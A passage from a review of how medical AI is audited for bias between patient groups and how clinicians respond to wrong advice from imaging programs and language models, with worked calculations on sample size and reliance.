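2. Collect past scans that the developers did not use in training.
3. Establish what each patient had, using a reference standard that does not depend on the program's output.
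4. Add each patient's age, sex, ethnicity and other group data from the hospital record.
5. Run the program and count the correct flags, misses, false alarms and correct clearances in each group.
6. Calculate each group's rates with a margin of error, and compare them.

An audit may miss a gap that exists. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests audit methods on artificial data with a known bias, gives three explanations for an audit that finds no gap: there is none, the auditors looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. The printed output looks the same in all three cases. Auditors can also find a gap that comes from the records rather than the program.

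Biased labels can produce either mistake. Suppose 100 patients in an under-served group have a disease, and doctors recorded 20 of them as healthy. A program that learned to copy the doctors exactly would clear those 20, and the audit would show no misses. A better program that flagged all 100 would appear to have raised 20 false alarms. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, used this argument against the 2021 chest X-ray audit, which split the same collections at random into training and test records. They point out that if the test labels are accurate enough to reveal a bias, the training labels are too, and then it is hard to see how the program learned the bias from them. For mislabelled records, they recommend labelling the images again. Relabelling will not help if the label measures the wrong thing, as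 in the care-management algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness and so underestimated Black patients' needs.

Past records also contain little information about patients who were never tested. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper that *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) cites. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 100 patients with a disease. Doctors order the confirming test for 90 in the first group and 60 in the second. The program catches 90% of the confirmed cases in both groups, so an audit of the records shows no gap in sensitivity. If the program catches only half of the untested cases, which may be harder to spot, its true sensitivity is 86% in the first group and 74% in the second.

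Data on which group a patient belongs to are often missing, and not at random. Many audits use MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues explain that it has race and insurance data only for patients admitted to intensive care, which leaves about 100,000 X-rays without them. An audit of this collection by race therefore covers the sickest patients and leaves out people who were seen only in the emergency department.

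Groups also overlap. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 80% for Black women and white men and 90% for Black men and white women, with equal numbers of cases in each group. Its sensitivity is then 85% for women, men, Black patients and white patients alike, so auditors who check sex and race separately will miss the 10-point gaps. Testing every combination makes false positives more likely. If auditors run 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, they can expect about one false positive even when no gaps exist.

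A gap between recorded groups may have another cause. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, note that differences between the sexes on chest X-rays often come from tubes and other devices visible in the image. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), a brain-scan model performed much the same across age, sex and race, but less evenly across scanner makers on two types of MRI scan. Most of its training scans came from Siemens machines, so the scanner results would matter more than those for age and sex to a hospital that uses another make.

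### How many patients an audit needs

Sensitivity is a share of confirmed cases, so the precision of the estimate depends on how many confirmed cases a group contains. Adding healthy patients does not help. The usual approximate formula, for a 95% margin of error, is:

Cases needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

To estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 196 confirmed cases (3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.0025). At a prevalence of 0.8%, roughly that of breast screening, a programme has to screen about 24,500 people from one group to find that many cases. If the group makes up 5% of the people screened, the programme has to screen about 490,000 people in total. Readers of subgroup results from the NHS breast-screening studies therefore need to consider the number of cancers in each group.

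Comparing two groups takes even more patients. With 196 cases in each, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 7 points, because both estimates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 85% in one group and 80% in the other, the auditor needs about 900 cases per group, or about 113,000 people screened in each.

Most studies of commercial software are too small for this. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, did a similar calculation for programs that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. At 10% prevalence and a target sensitivity of 90%, a study would need at least 139 tuberculosis cases of each sex, or about 2,800 patients in total. One study they used as an example had 1,232 patients. They estimated that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets were probably too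 small even to compare men with women, who usually make up the two largest groups in an audit.

They also calculated how badly a program could do in one group without contradicting its published average:

Lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ the group's share of patients

Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray program, had an average sensitivity of 84% across a set of studies in which women made up 47% of the patients. If every missed case were in a woman, its sensitivity for women would be only 66%. For Asian patients, who typically make up 14% of a dataset, it could in theory be zero. Such extremes are very unlikely, but an overall figure cannot rule out much smaller gaps that would still matter.

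### Chest X-ray audits

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues ran the audit that set the pattern for later work. They trained the same kind of neural network on each of three large public collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined, which held 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. One label the networks learned to predict was "no finding", meaning that the X-ray showed none of the listed diseases. The researchers then counted how many patients with a recorded disease the networks had labelled "no finding". They used the same cut-off for all patients and averaged the results of five training runs.

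In the Boston collection, the programs missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The rates were often even higher for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The programs also missed disease more often in women and younger patients in the Stanford collection, CheXpert, and in the combined data. In the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, they missed disease most often in men and patients over 80, though the test set had only 37 "no finding" X-rays from patients over 80. The institutes' hospital also selects patients for research, so they may differ from patients elsewhere.

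Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated how likely a patient was to be ill after the same programs had called them healthy. The pattern was different on this measure, with women doing better than men and young people better than old. The difference comes from how common illness is in each group. Suppose a program misses 30% of ill patients among the young and 15% among the old. In a group of 1,000 young patients, 100 of them ill, it wrongly clears 30 and correctly clears 810, so about 4% of those it clears are ill. In a group of 1,000 older patients, 500 of them ill, it wrongly clears 75 and correctly clears 400, so about 16% of those it clears are ill.

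The groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. The researchers argued that the programs were therefore not simply noisier for under-served groups, since noise would have raised both kinds of error. Bernhardt and colleagues had another explanation. A program will tend to give higher "healthy" scores to a group in which more people are healthy. With one cut-off for everyone, it will then clear a larger share of that group's sick members and raise fewer false alarms, even if all the records are accurate. In the Stanford collection, 7% to 9% of X-rays from women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% from women under 40.

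Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the programs were fair. They accepted that the cause of a disparity may make no difference to a patient who goes home undiagnosed, but it determines the remedy, because different cut-offs can correct for differences in prevalence but not for wrong labels. They also noted that the labels came from software that read radiologists' reports. On "no finding", that software scored as low as 0.76 against radiologists' labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Nobody had checked whether the software worked equally well for every patient group, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledged.

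Another way to set the cut-off is to fix the overall false-alarm rate in advance. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* reports that Glocker and colleagues fixed it at 20% on the Stanford collection. Compared with the average across groups, performance was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women on "no finding" and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on fluid around the lung.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, examined CheXzero, a newer kind of program. It learned from X-rays paired with their written reports, without disease labels, so there was some hope that it would pick up less human bias. On 666 Stanford X-rays with reference labels from radiologists, it was about as accurate overall as the three radiologists it was compared with, but the rate at which it missed disease varied more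 between patient groups. In the Boston data, it wrongly called patients healthy more often if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40, and the rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points.

The comparison with radiologists is weaker than it looks, because Black patients supply only about 5% of the images in the full Stanford collection. If the test set has the same mix, it contains about 36 X-rays from Black patients, and only some of those show any one disease. Some of the other gaps the team found are also hard to accept as reported. Of 48 findings tested on Spanish X-rays, 45 had a gap of more than 20 points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. The gap was 100 points for breathing tubes in the neck, but only 163 images showed such tubes, and few of those may have come from young adults. Even so, an age gap across nearly all the findings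 is unlikely to be due to chance.

By 2026 researchers were also looking for patient groups that the records did not identify. Bissoto and colleagues trained a program to recognise enlarged hearts on the Stanford X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. Its sensitivity was 47% overall, and between 39% and 60% in groups defined by recorded information such as age, race, and the angle of the X-ray. They then used clustering, which sorts images by similarity without being told what to look for, and found 15 groups, with sensitivities from 10% to 98%. The group at 10% consisted largely of men with a high body mass index. Pacemakers were a defining feature of another of the worst-performing groups. The recorded information only partly explained several of the groups, and did not explain one at all.

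Part of that wider range comes from the method, because the clustering used the program's own predictions. The group with 98% sensitivity had a specificity of 2%, so the program had called nearly everyone in it ill. Finding such a group can show a hospital where the software fails, but it isn't evidence of unfairness to any recognisable set of patients.

In the same test, the program had a higher sensitivity for Black patients than for white patients (60% against 43%) and a lower specificity (89% against 94%), so it missed a smaller share of Black patients' enlarged hearts but raised false alarms more often. This is the reverse of the 2021 result for "no finding". The direction of a bias can change with the disease, so an audit of one finding is weak evidence of bias in another.

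All these programs were built for research, and there is much less evidence on the products hospitals buy. Walston and colleagues collected 545 validation studies, published up to November 2024, of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 of the studies gave both results and patient numbers for any group defined by sex, age or ethnicity, and only eight did so for ethnicity. Later studies were no more likely to include group results than earlier ones, and studies funded by manufacturers included them about as often as the rest. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review that found information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4% of FDA-approved devices.

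### Audits of large language models

An LLM that works from written notes allows a simpler audit. Researchers write one case, change only the patient's stated background, and compare the answers. Any consistent difference comes from that change. The design needs no reference standard, and it avoids small groups because researchers can write as many versions as they like.

Omar and colleagues tested nine LLMs on 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that varied the patient's description, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which summarises the study, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the patient was described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven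 times as often as for other groups. They also suggested advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes than for other patients with the same symptoms. All nine models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines explained them.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports a similar audit of three Chinese models, Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie. Sex, ethnicity, income and insurance changed the answers more often than education did, and the effects differed between models. Qwen, for example, recommended transfer to another hospital more often for uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower. A hospital could not assume that results for one LLM apply to another LLM or to the next version of the same one.

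The design cannot show which answer is right. If an LLM sends a homeless patient to urgent care and an otherwise identical patient home, it may be overtreating the first or undertreating the second. Sometimes the difference is justified, since a homeless patient may have nowhere to recover. In some tasks, though, researchers can compare answers with real outcomes or established medical knowledge. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, mentions a study in which GPT-3.5-turbo predicted death rates of 56.54% for white patients and up to 62.25% for Black patients. That gap would be a bias only if the real death rates did not differ in the same way.

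These cases are also tidier than real notes because they state the patient's background openly, while a clinician may leave it out or record only indirect signs of it, such as an address or type of insurance. The 1.7 million answers all concern the same 1,000 cases, so the large total makes the estimates for those cases precise but does not make the cases typical of an emergency department.

### Whether the fixes work

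Using a different cut-off for each group is the simplest fix. If the program misses more disease in young women, the hospital lowers their cut-off until the rates match. Bernhardt and colleagues list this among the legitimate ways to correct for differences in prevalence. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues agree that it can equalise missed disease, but they found many flaws in it:

- The hospital has to know each patient's group, and people may describe their ethnicity differently at different times.
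- The number of cut-offs multiplies. Two sexes, four ethnic groups and four age bands need 32, and some of those groups will have too few cases to set one reliably.
- Lowering the cut-off for one group raises its false alarms. To match both error rates at once, the hospital may have to make the program deliberately worse for the group it serves best.

A fix for bias can close the gap in error rates between patient groups without helping anyone. If a program misses 20% of cases in one group and 10% in another, raising the second group's rate to 20% makes the two equal. Audits of a fix therefore need to report each group's error rates before and after the change, as well as the gap between them.

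Retraining has produced better results, at least on the data used for training. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on the Boston data, using either ordinary training or one of five methods intended to make models fairer or more robust. Some of these methods give more weight to small groups, and others penalise the model if its internal features reveal a patient's age, race or sex. With ordinary training, the rates at which the models missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several of the methods closed this gap with about the same overall accuracy.

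For "no finding", the models with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger gaps in calibration, as expected from the mathematical conflict between these measures. They also had lower average precision, which reflects how many of the flags are correct.

The gains in fairness often failed to carry over to other hospitals. The team tested the Boston models on X-rays from five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were reliably more accurate elsewhere, but fairer models were not reliably fairer. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another 3 the link was weak. The team also trained a model on Stanford data and tested it on the Boston data. At Stanford it wrongly labelled men and women as healthy at almost the same rate, but in Boston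 the rate was 0.8 points higher for men and 3.9 points higher for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Models that held the least information about patients' demographics kept their fairness best in new hospitals. Removing this information is hard, because leaving race out of the inputs does not remove it from the image. In the 2025 audit, a simple classifier using CheXzero's internal features could recognise race from the X-ray alone, while the radiologists did barely better than guessing. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can also create new bias. For instance, if a disease is more common in one sex, a model that has to ignore sex may lose some of the evidence for the disease.

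An easier fix for models that take written instructions is to tell them about the patient. In 2025, Yang and colleagues added sex, age or race to CheXzero's prompt, as in "the female patient has pneumonia". The gaps between patient groups shrank for some findings, such as cloudy areas in the lung, but not for pneumonia.

Better training data is in principle the most promising remedy, since having too few examples from a group is one cause of bias. Collecting real scans takes years, so some teams generate artificial ones. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), training first on artificial X-rays improved overall performance and reduced the gap between the best- and worst-served groups by an average of 16.0% in tests on data unlike the training data. The gap in missed disease between groups defined by sex and age narrowed on all four test collections.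 These results are encouraging, but a 10-point gap reduced by 16% would still be 8.4 points wide. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) tested reweighting the data and constraining the model to equalised odds, and found that bias on chest X-rays tended to fall only slightly.

Few of these fixes have been properly tested outside the hospital that supplied the data. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of ways to reduce bias. Only four had validated their method on data from another hospital or an independent dataset, and a fifth had done so in part. One of the four addressed differences in patients' skin colour in images of skin lesions, while the others addressed differences between hospitals or between surgeons. The review's largest study, by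 Barda and colleagues, recalibrated two risk scores for groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity, income and immigration history. It had more than a million patients for each score and at least 5,000 in every group, which few imaging studies could match, but all of them came from the same Israeli health organisation. None of the 16 methods reached the reviewers' top level of evidence, which requires testing in real clinical work.

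### From the AI's output to the final decision

Closing a gap between patient groups in the software's output may still leave a gap in their care, because a reader usually decides whether to act on that output. Suppose retraining brings a program's sensitivity to 90% in two groups with 100 cases each. If readers dismiss 5 of the 90 correct flags in one group and 15 in the other, and catch none of the cases the program missed, the final sensitivities are 85% and 75%. Readers might dismiss more correct flags in one group if its scans were harder to interpret or its records included less patient history.

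Readers can also close a gap left by the software. Suppose a biased program catches 90 of 100 cases in one group and 80 of 100 in another. If readers recover 2 of the 10 misses in the first group and 12 of the 20 in the second, both groups finish at 92%. An audit of the software alone would then report a gap that is absent from the final readings. It is unsafe to count on readers to do this, however. Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that radiologists had smaller gaps than the software, but the radiologists were working without it. Experiments with readers are needed to test whether people correct a biased program when they can see its answer.

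Yang and colleagues warned in 2023 that a fair model does not guarantee equitable outcomes, but they tested only the software's output. An audit that went further would need each patient's group, the AI's output, the reader's final decision and a reference standard, with enough confirmed cases in every group. Only hospitals that have already used the software on patients and stored both its output and the reader's decision could have all of this in their past records.

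## Experiments in which readers are given wrong AI advice

Past records seldom include both the AI's output and the reader's decision, so researchers usually use experiments to study how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice. They take cases with a known diagnosis, show clinicians advice that is wrong for some of them, and compare the clinicians' decisions with those made unaided or with correct advice. These decisions don't affect anyone's treatment, so researchers can include far more errors than a hospital would tolerate.

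Researchers can plant the wrong advice or use mistakes that a working program has made. If they plant it, they can show the same case with the right suggestion to some readers and a wrong one to others, so the difficulty of the case cannot explain the difference in their answers. A working program's mistakes are more realistic, but the cases it gets wrong are often hard for people too, as the Stockholm comparison of brain-bleed programs showed, so readers may do badly on them whatever the program suggests. Researchers therefore need the same cases to be read without AI as well, often by the same readers several weeks apart so that they have time to forget the images.

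### Wrong ratings and false alarms

The best-known experiment of this kind dates from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each mammogram was a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. There was no such product. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves, made the first 10 correct so that the radiologists would come to trust them, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

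| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The left-hand column shows readers with good advice, not readers working alone, so some of the drop comes from losing that help. The table also shows that good advice can hide differences in skill. The three groups were within three points of each other when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on those cases would have thought them equally safe.

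People also defer to wrong advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Double reading has the same weakness if the second reader can see what the first wrote, which is a good reason for the two to judge the scan separately.

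False alarms can mislead readers in the same way as wrong ratings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Some of the marks pointed to harmless variations in the blood vessels instead. On the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for readers with moderate experience and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group made only 30 readings, but the pattern matches the mammography results except in the size of the effect on experts.

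*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) also found that wrong advice affected more experienced trainees less. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast cases, written as reports without images, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. For each case, half the residents saw a correct estimate and half saw a wrong one. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. On the cancer cases alone, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all finished a rotation in breast imaging, were right in 90.7% of cases with a correct estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one.

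On a scale of 1 to 5, the advanced residents gave a median trust rating of 5 to the correct estimates and 1 to the wrong ones, while the early-stage residents gave 4 and 3. The errors were easier to spot because each wrong estimate differed from the correct one by at least 33 percentage points, and the written report had already described what the images showed. Choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories on a real mammogram leaves much more room for doubt, which may be why very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment still went wrong on more than half of the misleading cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to a program more when its output is harder to check.

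### Cancers that the AI does not mark

A wrong suggestion gives the reader something to disagree with, but when software misses a cancer, the reader sees an unmarked image, just as they would if the software had correctly found no cancer.

In 2026, Taib and colleagues had ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme interpret 60 mammography examinations with and without AI prompts, some of them wrong, while a camera recorded where they looked. According to Sánchez, the readers' median sensitivity on the cancers the AI had missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test.

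The overall effect of a 32-point loss on the missed cancers depends on how many cancers the software misses. If it misses 10% of them, the loss lowers total sensitivity by 3.2 points, and readers need to gain only 3.6 points on the remaining 90% to make up for it. If it misses 30%, they need to gain almost 14 points on the other 70%. A program with mediocre sensitivity can therefore lower readers' total sensitivity even if every mark it makes is correct.

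### Wrong answers from a language model

LLMs give wrong answers in fluent prose, often with references. The most complete record of how physicians respond is a dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, a preprint from August 2026. Its 46 physicians worked in 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. They gave a first answer, then saw the answer of an LLM tool called CORA and the guideline and textbook passages it was based on. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then gave their final answer.

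With CORA's help, the physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, going by the published counts, so the physicians with its help were still less accurate than CORA alone.

The researchers then separated the cases in which the physician thought at least one passage supported the answer from those in which the physician thought none did:

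| | At least one passage seemed to support the answer | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, LLM right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, LLM wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer when they thought no passage supported it. When they thought a passage did support it, they gave up their own correct answer 15 times out of 23. No passage can actually have supported a wrong answer, but Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

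These physicians were sensible to go by the references, because doing so usually worked. Among the disagreements in which one side was right, the LLM was right in 84% of cases (121 of 144) when a passage seemed to support it, and in 67% (50 of 75) when none did. But going by the references failed in the cases where the physician was the only safeguard.

The figures for resistance are based on only 48 decisions, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the LLM's answer. Physicians whom the answer had already persuaded might have rated the passages more generously, in which case they saw support in the passages because they had deferred to the answer, not the other way around. Settling this would require randomly assigning good, irrelevant and missing references to right and wrong answers, as Chanda and colleagues propose. Their study also excluded questions for which CORA had not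 found enough evidence, about half of the original pool, so physicians using such a tool freely would see weak references more often.

A physician and an LLM can independently reach the same wrong diagnosis, so part of what looks like automation bias is coincidence. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happened in 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family physicians and simulated patients. An LLM assistant listened to every consultation and generated suggestions, but the physicians saw them in only some. When the leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if it was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden.

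Only the 17-point difference could be due to showing physicians the suggestions, and it was not statistically significant. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, physicians would have seemed to go along with most of the assistant's mistakes. The assistant helped overall, with the right diagnosis among the physician's top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% of those without it, but physicians without it were not allowed to look anything up. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

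### When the AI is rarely wrong

The AI advice in all of these experiments was often wrong. The suggestions were wrong on 30% of the main set of mammograms in the 2023 experiment, and the residents' risk estimates were wrong half the time. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a program that was almost always right. Eight pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, each judged 658 lung cases with and without the program, four weeks apart, for a total of 5,264 pairs of readings. Their accuracy was 83.2% alone and 91.7% with the program. In 477 pairs the pathologist was wrong alone and right with the program, and in 32 the pathologist was right alone and wrong with it.

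The program's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. The pathologist's final answer matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the program, so only 12 answers, or 0.2% of all assisted readings, went from right to wrong. This suggests that the program misled few readers.

The rate is much higher if it counts only the readings that pathologists would have gotten right without the program. They ended up with the right answer in just 26 of the 120 readings. Even if they would have gotten all 26 right on their own, the wrong prediction turned 12 of 38 correct answers into wrong ones, or nearly a third. Physicians who saw a wrong answer from CORA gave up their own correct one about as often (35%). The pathologists were misled less often overall mainly because the program seldom gave a wrong prediction when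 they would otherwise have been right. The 120 readings also cover only about 15 cases, each seen by eight people, so a few unusual slides could have changed the result.

The two reliance rates, together with the reader's own accuracy, show how accurate a program has to be before it helps. The errors that its advice corrects and the errors that it creates balance when:

AI error rate = h × a ÷ (h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − r))

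Here h is the reader's own error rate, a is adoption of correct advice and r is resistance to wrong advice. With the rates that Chanda and colleagues measured, 64.3% for adoption and 64.6% for resistance, the limits are:

| Reader's accuracy alone | AI error rate above which the advice does more harm than good |
|---|---|
| 70.8% | 43% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 95% | 9% |

A weak reader benefits from almost any decent program, but a reader who is right 95% of the time benefits only if the program is wrong less than 9% of the time. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious and assumes that the reader's errors are unrelated to the AI's. It also uses the same reliance rates for every reader, although experts in most of these experiments resisted wrong advice better than beginners, which would raise the AI error rate at which they still benefit. The calculation explains why experiments can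 reach opposite results without contradicting each other. The 2023 mammography experiment was designed to show how much wrong advice can mislead readers, and the lung experiment shows how often a good program misleads them.

### What reduces automation bias

#### Recording one's own answer first

Recording a first answer does not ensure that readers keep it when an AI contradicts them. Every physician in the dermatology experiment recorded one, and they still dropped 17 of the 48 correct answers that the LLM contradicted.

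Whether physicians see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own may matter less for average accuracy than advocates of a particular order hope. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a randomised trial in 2026. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, both led to better diagnoses than conventional reference sources, and the physicians working with the AI did not reliably beat the AI alone. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues found no clear benefit from access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that physicians with access had a median score of 76% on complex written cases, against 74% for those without, while GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. The physicians with access must have passed over a good deal of correct advice, or failed to ask for it, because wrong advice cannot be the main reason for that gap.

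Reading order also affects an LLM's output, since the model may repeat the suspected diagnoses a physician enters before asking for a second opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight LLMs in 21 configurations on 61 difficult published cases. They first gave each model the case alone, and then the case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and an instruction to do its own analysis.

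When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 20.4 percentage points more often, partly by copying. When the clinician's list left it out, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. Some models also repeated dangerous next steps that the clinician had suggested. The simplest remedy is for the physician to write down her answer but keep it out of the chat until the model has replied. Lopez and colleagues also tried telling three models that the clinician was unsure. All three recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of the good ones.

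#### Explanations

Developers often add explanations to their software, such as a coloured overlay on the part of an image that most influenced the result, so that readers can catch its mistakes. In a randomised experiment published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with advice from a systematically biased AI system, meaning one that erred in a consistent direction. Bokov and colleagues report that the biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy and that image explanations did not eliminate the effect.

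Explanations can add little even when the AI's advice is mostly good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when an overlay accompanied the prediction. The gain from adding the overlay was not statistically significant. The review also mentions an experiment with 118 non-clinicians in which one type of explanation scored clearly higher than the others on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Greater trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable.

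Some explanations make readers agree more often without making them better at judging when to agree. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists accepted both right and wrong diagnoses faster when shown heatmaps, and another in which lay people trusted an LLM's answers more when the answers came with references, even randomly chosen ones. Bokov and colleagues mention an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which physicians were more likely to agree with a diagnosis when they saw an LLM's explanation, although the explanations contained errors.

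Studies that give readers only correct advice cannot detect whether they would also accept wrong advice, because agreeing is always the right choice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* states that it used only correct advice. Its result shows that explanations can help people accept good advice, but not whether the same explanations would make them more likely to accept bad advice.

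#### Showing uncertainty

A program could flag its doubtful answers by showing readers how likely it is to be wrong about each patient. Showing a percentage risk of cancer is not enough. The radiology residents saw a precise-looking risk for every case, and the least experienced followed it when it was badly wrong.

Sánchez prefers explicit estimates of uncertainty to explanations that software generates after reaching a result, which can contradict one another and may not reflect how it reached that result. Chanda and colleagues suggest that LLM tools should say when their search for evidence was weak, and whether a reference proves the answer or only covers the same subject. These proposals are reasonable but rest on argument, and none of the experiments described here compared readers with and without such a warning. One difficulty may be that warnings help least on scans the main program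 has cleared, where readers are most likely to relax. The alerts from the Stanford group's brain-bleed monitor were least useful on those scans.

#### Training

Hospitals can introduce courses on the weaknesses of AI more easily than any other remedy. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour programme in AI literacy. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either an LLM's normal suggestions on six written cases or suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases. The physicians could consult the LLM as they wished. Those who saw the planted errors reasoned less accurately, so the training did not fully protect them. Sánchez points out that the trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show how much, if at all, the training reduced the damage.

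There is better evidence that clinical experience helps readers resist wrong AI advice, but it is indirect. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to years of practice, and the residents who resisted the wrong risk estimates had done the breast rotation but were also more senior than the residents they were compared with. Sánchez suggests that physicians practise listing possible diagnoses before consulting an AI and sometimes work without it, but he says nobody has yet evaluated either idea.

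### Whether readers narrow or widen gaps between patient groups

If a program is less accurate for one group of patients, readers see more wrong advice when diagnosing that group. The reliance rates from the dermatology experiment can be used to estimate the effect on readers' accuracy. Suppose readers working alone correctly diagnose 80% of patients in both group A and group B, and a program correctly diagnoses 95% of group A and 75% of group B. If the readers' errors are unrelated to the program's and they respond to its advice as the physicians in that experiment did, their final accuracy will be 91% in group A and 83% in group B.

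Accuracy improves for both groups, and the readers reduce the program's 20-point gap between them to 8 points. But there was no gap before the hospital introduced the program. If the program were right about only 60% of group B, that group's final accuracy would be 76%, lower than without the program, while group A's would still improve.

The same arithmetic can also favour the group that readers diagnose less accurately. If readers alone are right about 80% of group A and 70% of group B, and the program is right about 90% of both, the final figures are 89% and 85%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4. Whether AI narrows or widens a gap therefore depends on whether readers or the program had the higher error rate for that group to begin with. Average accuracy rises in all of these cases, so a hospital cannot use it to determine whether the gap has narrowed or widened.

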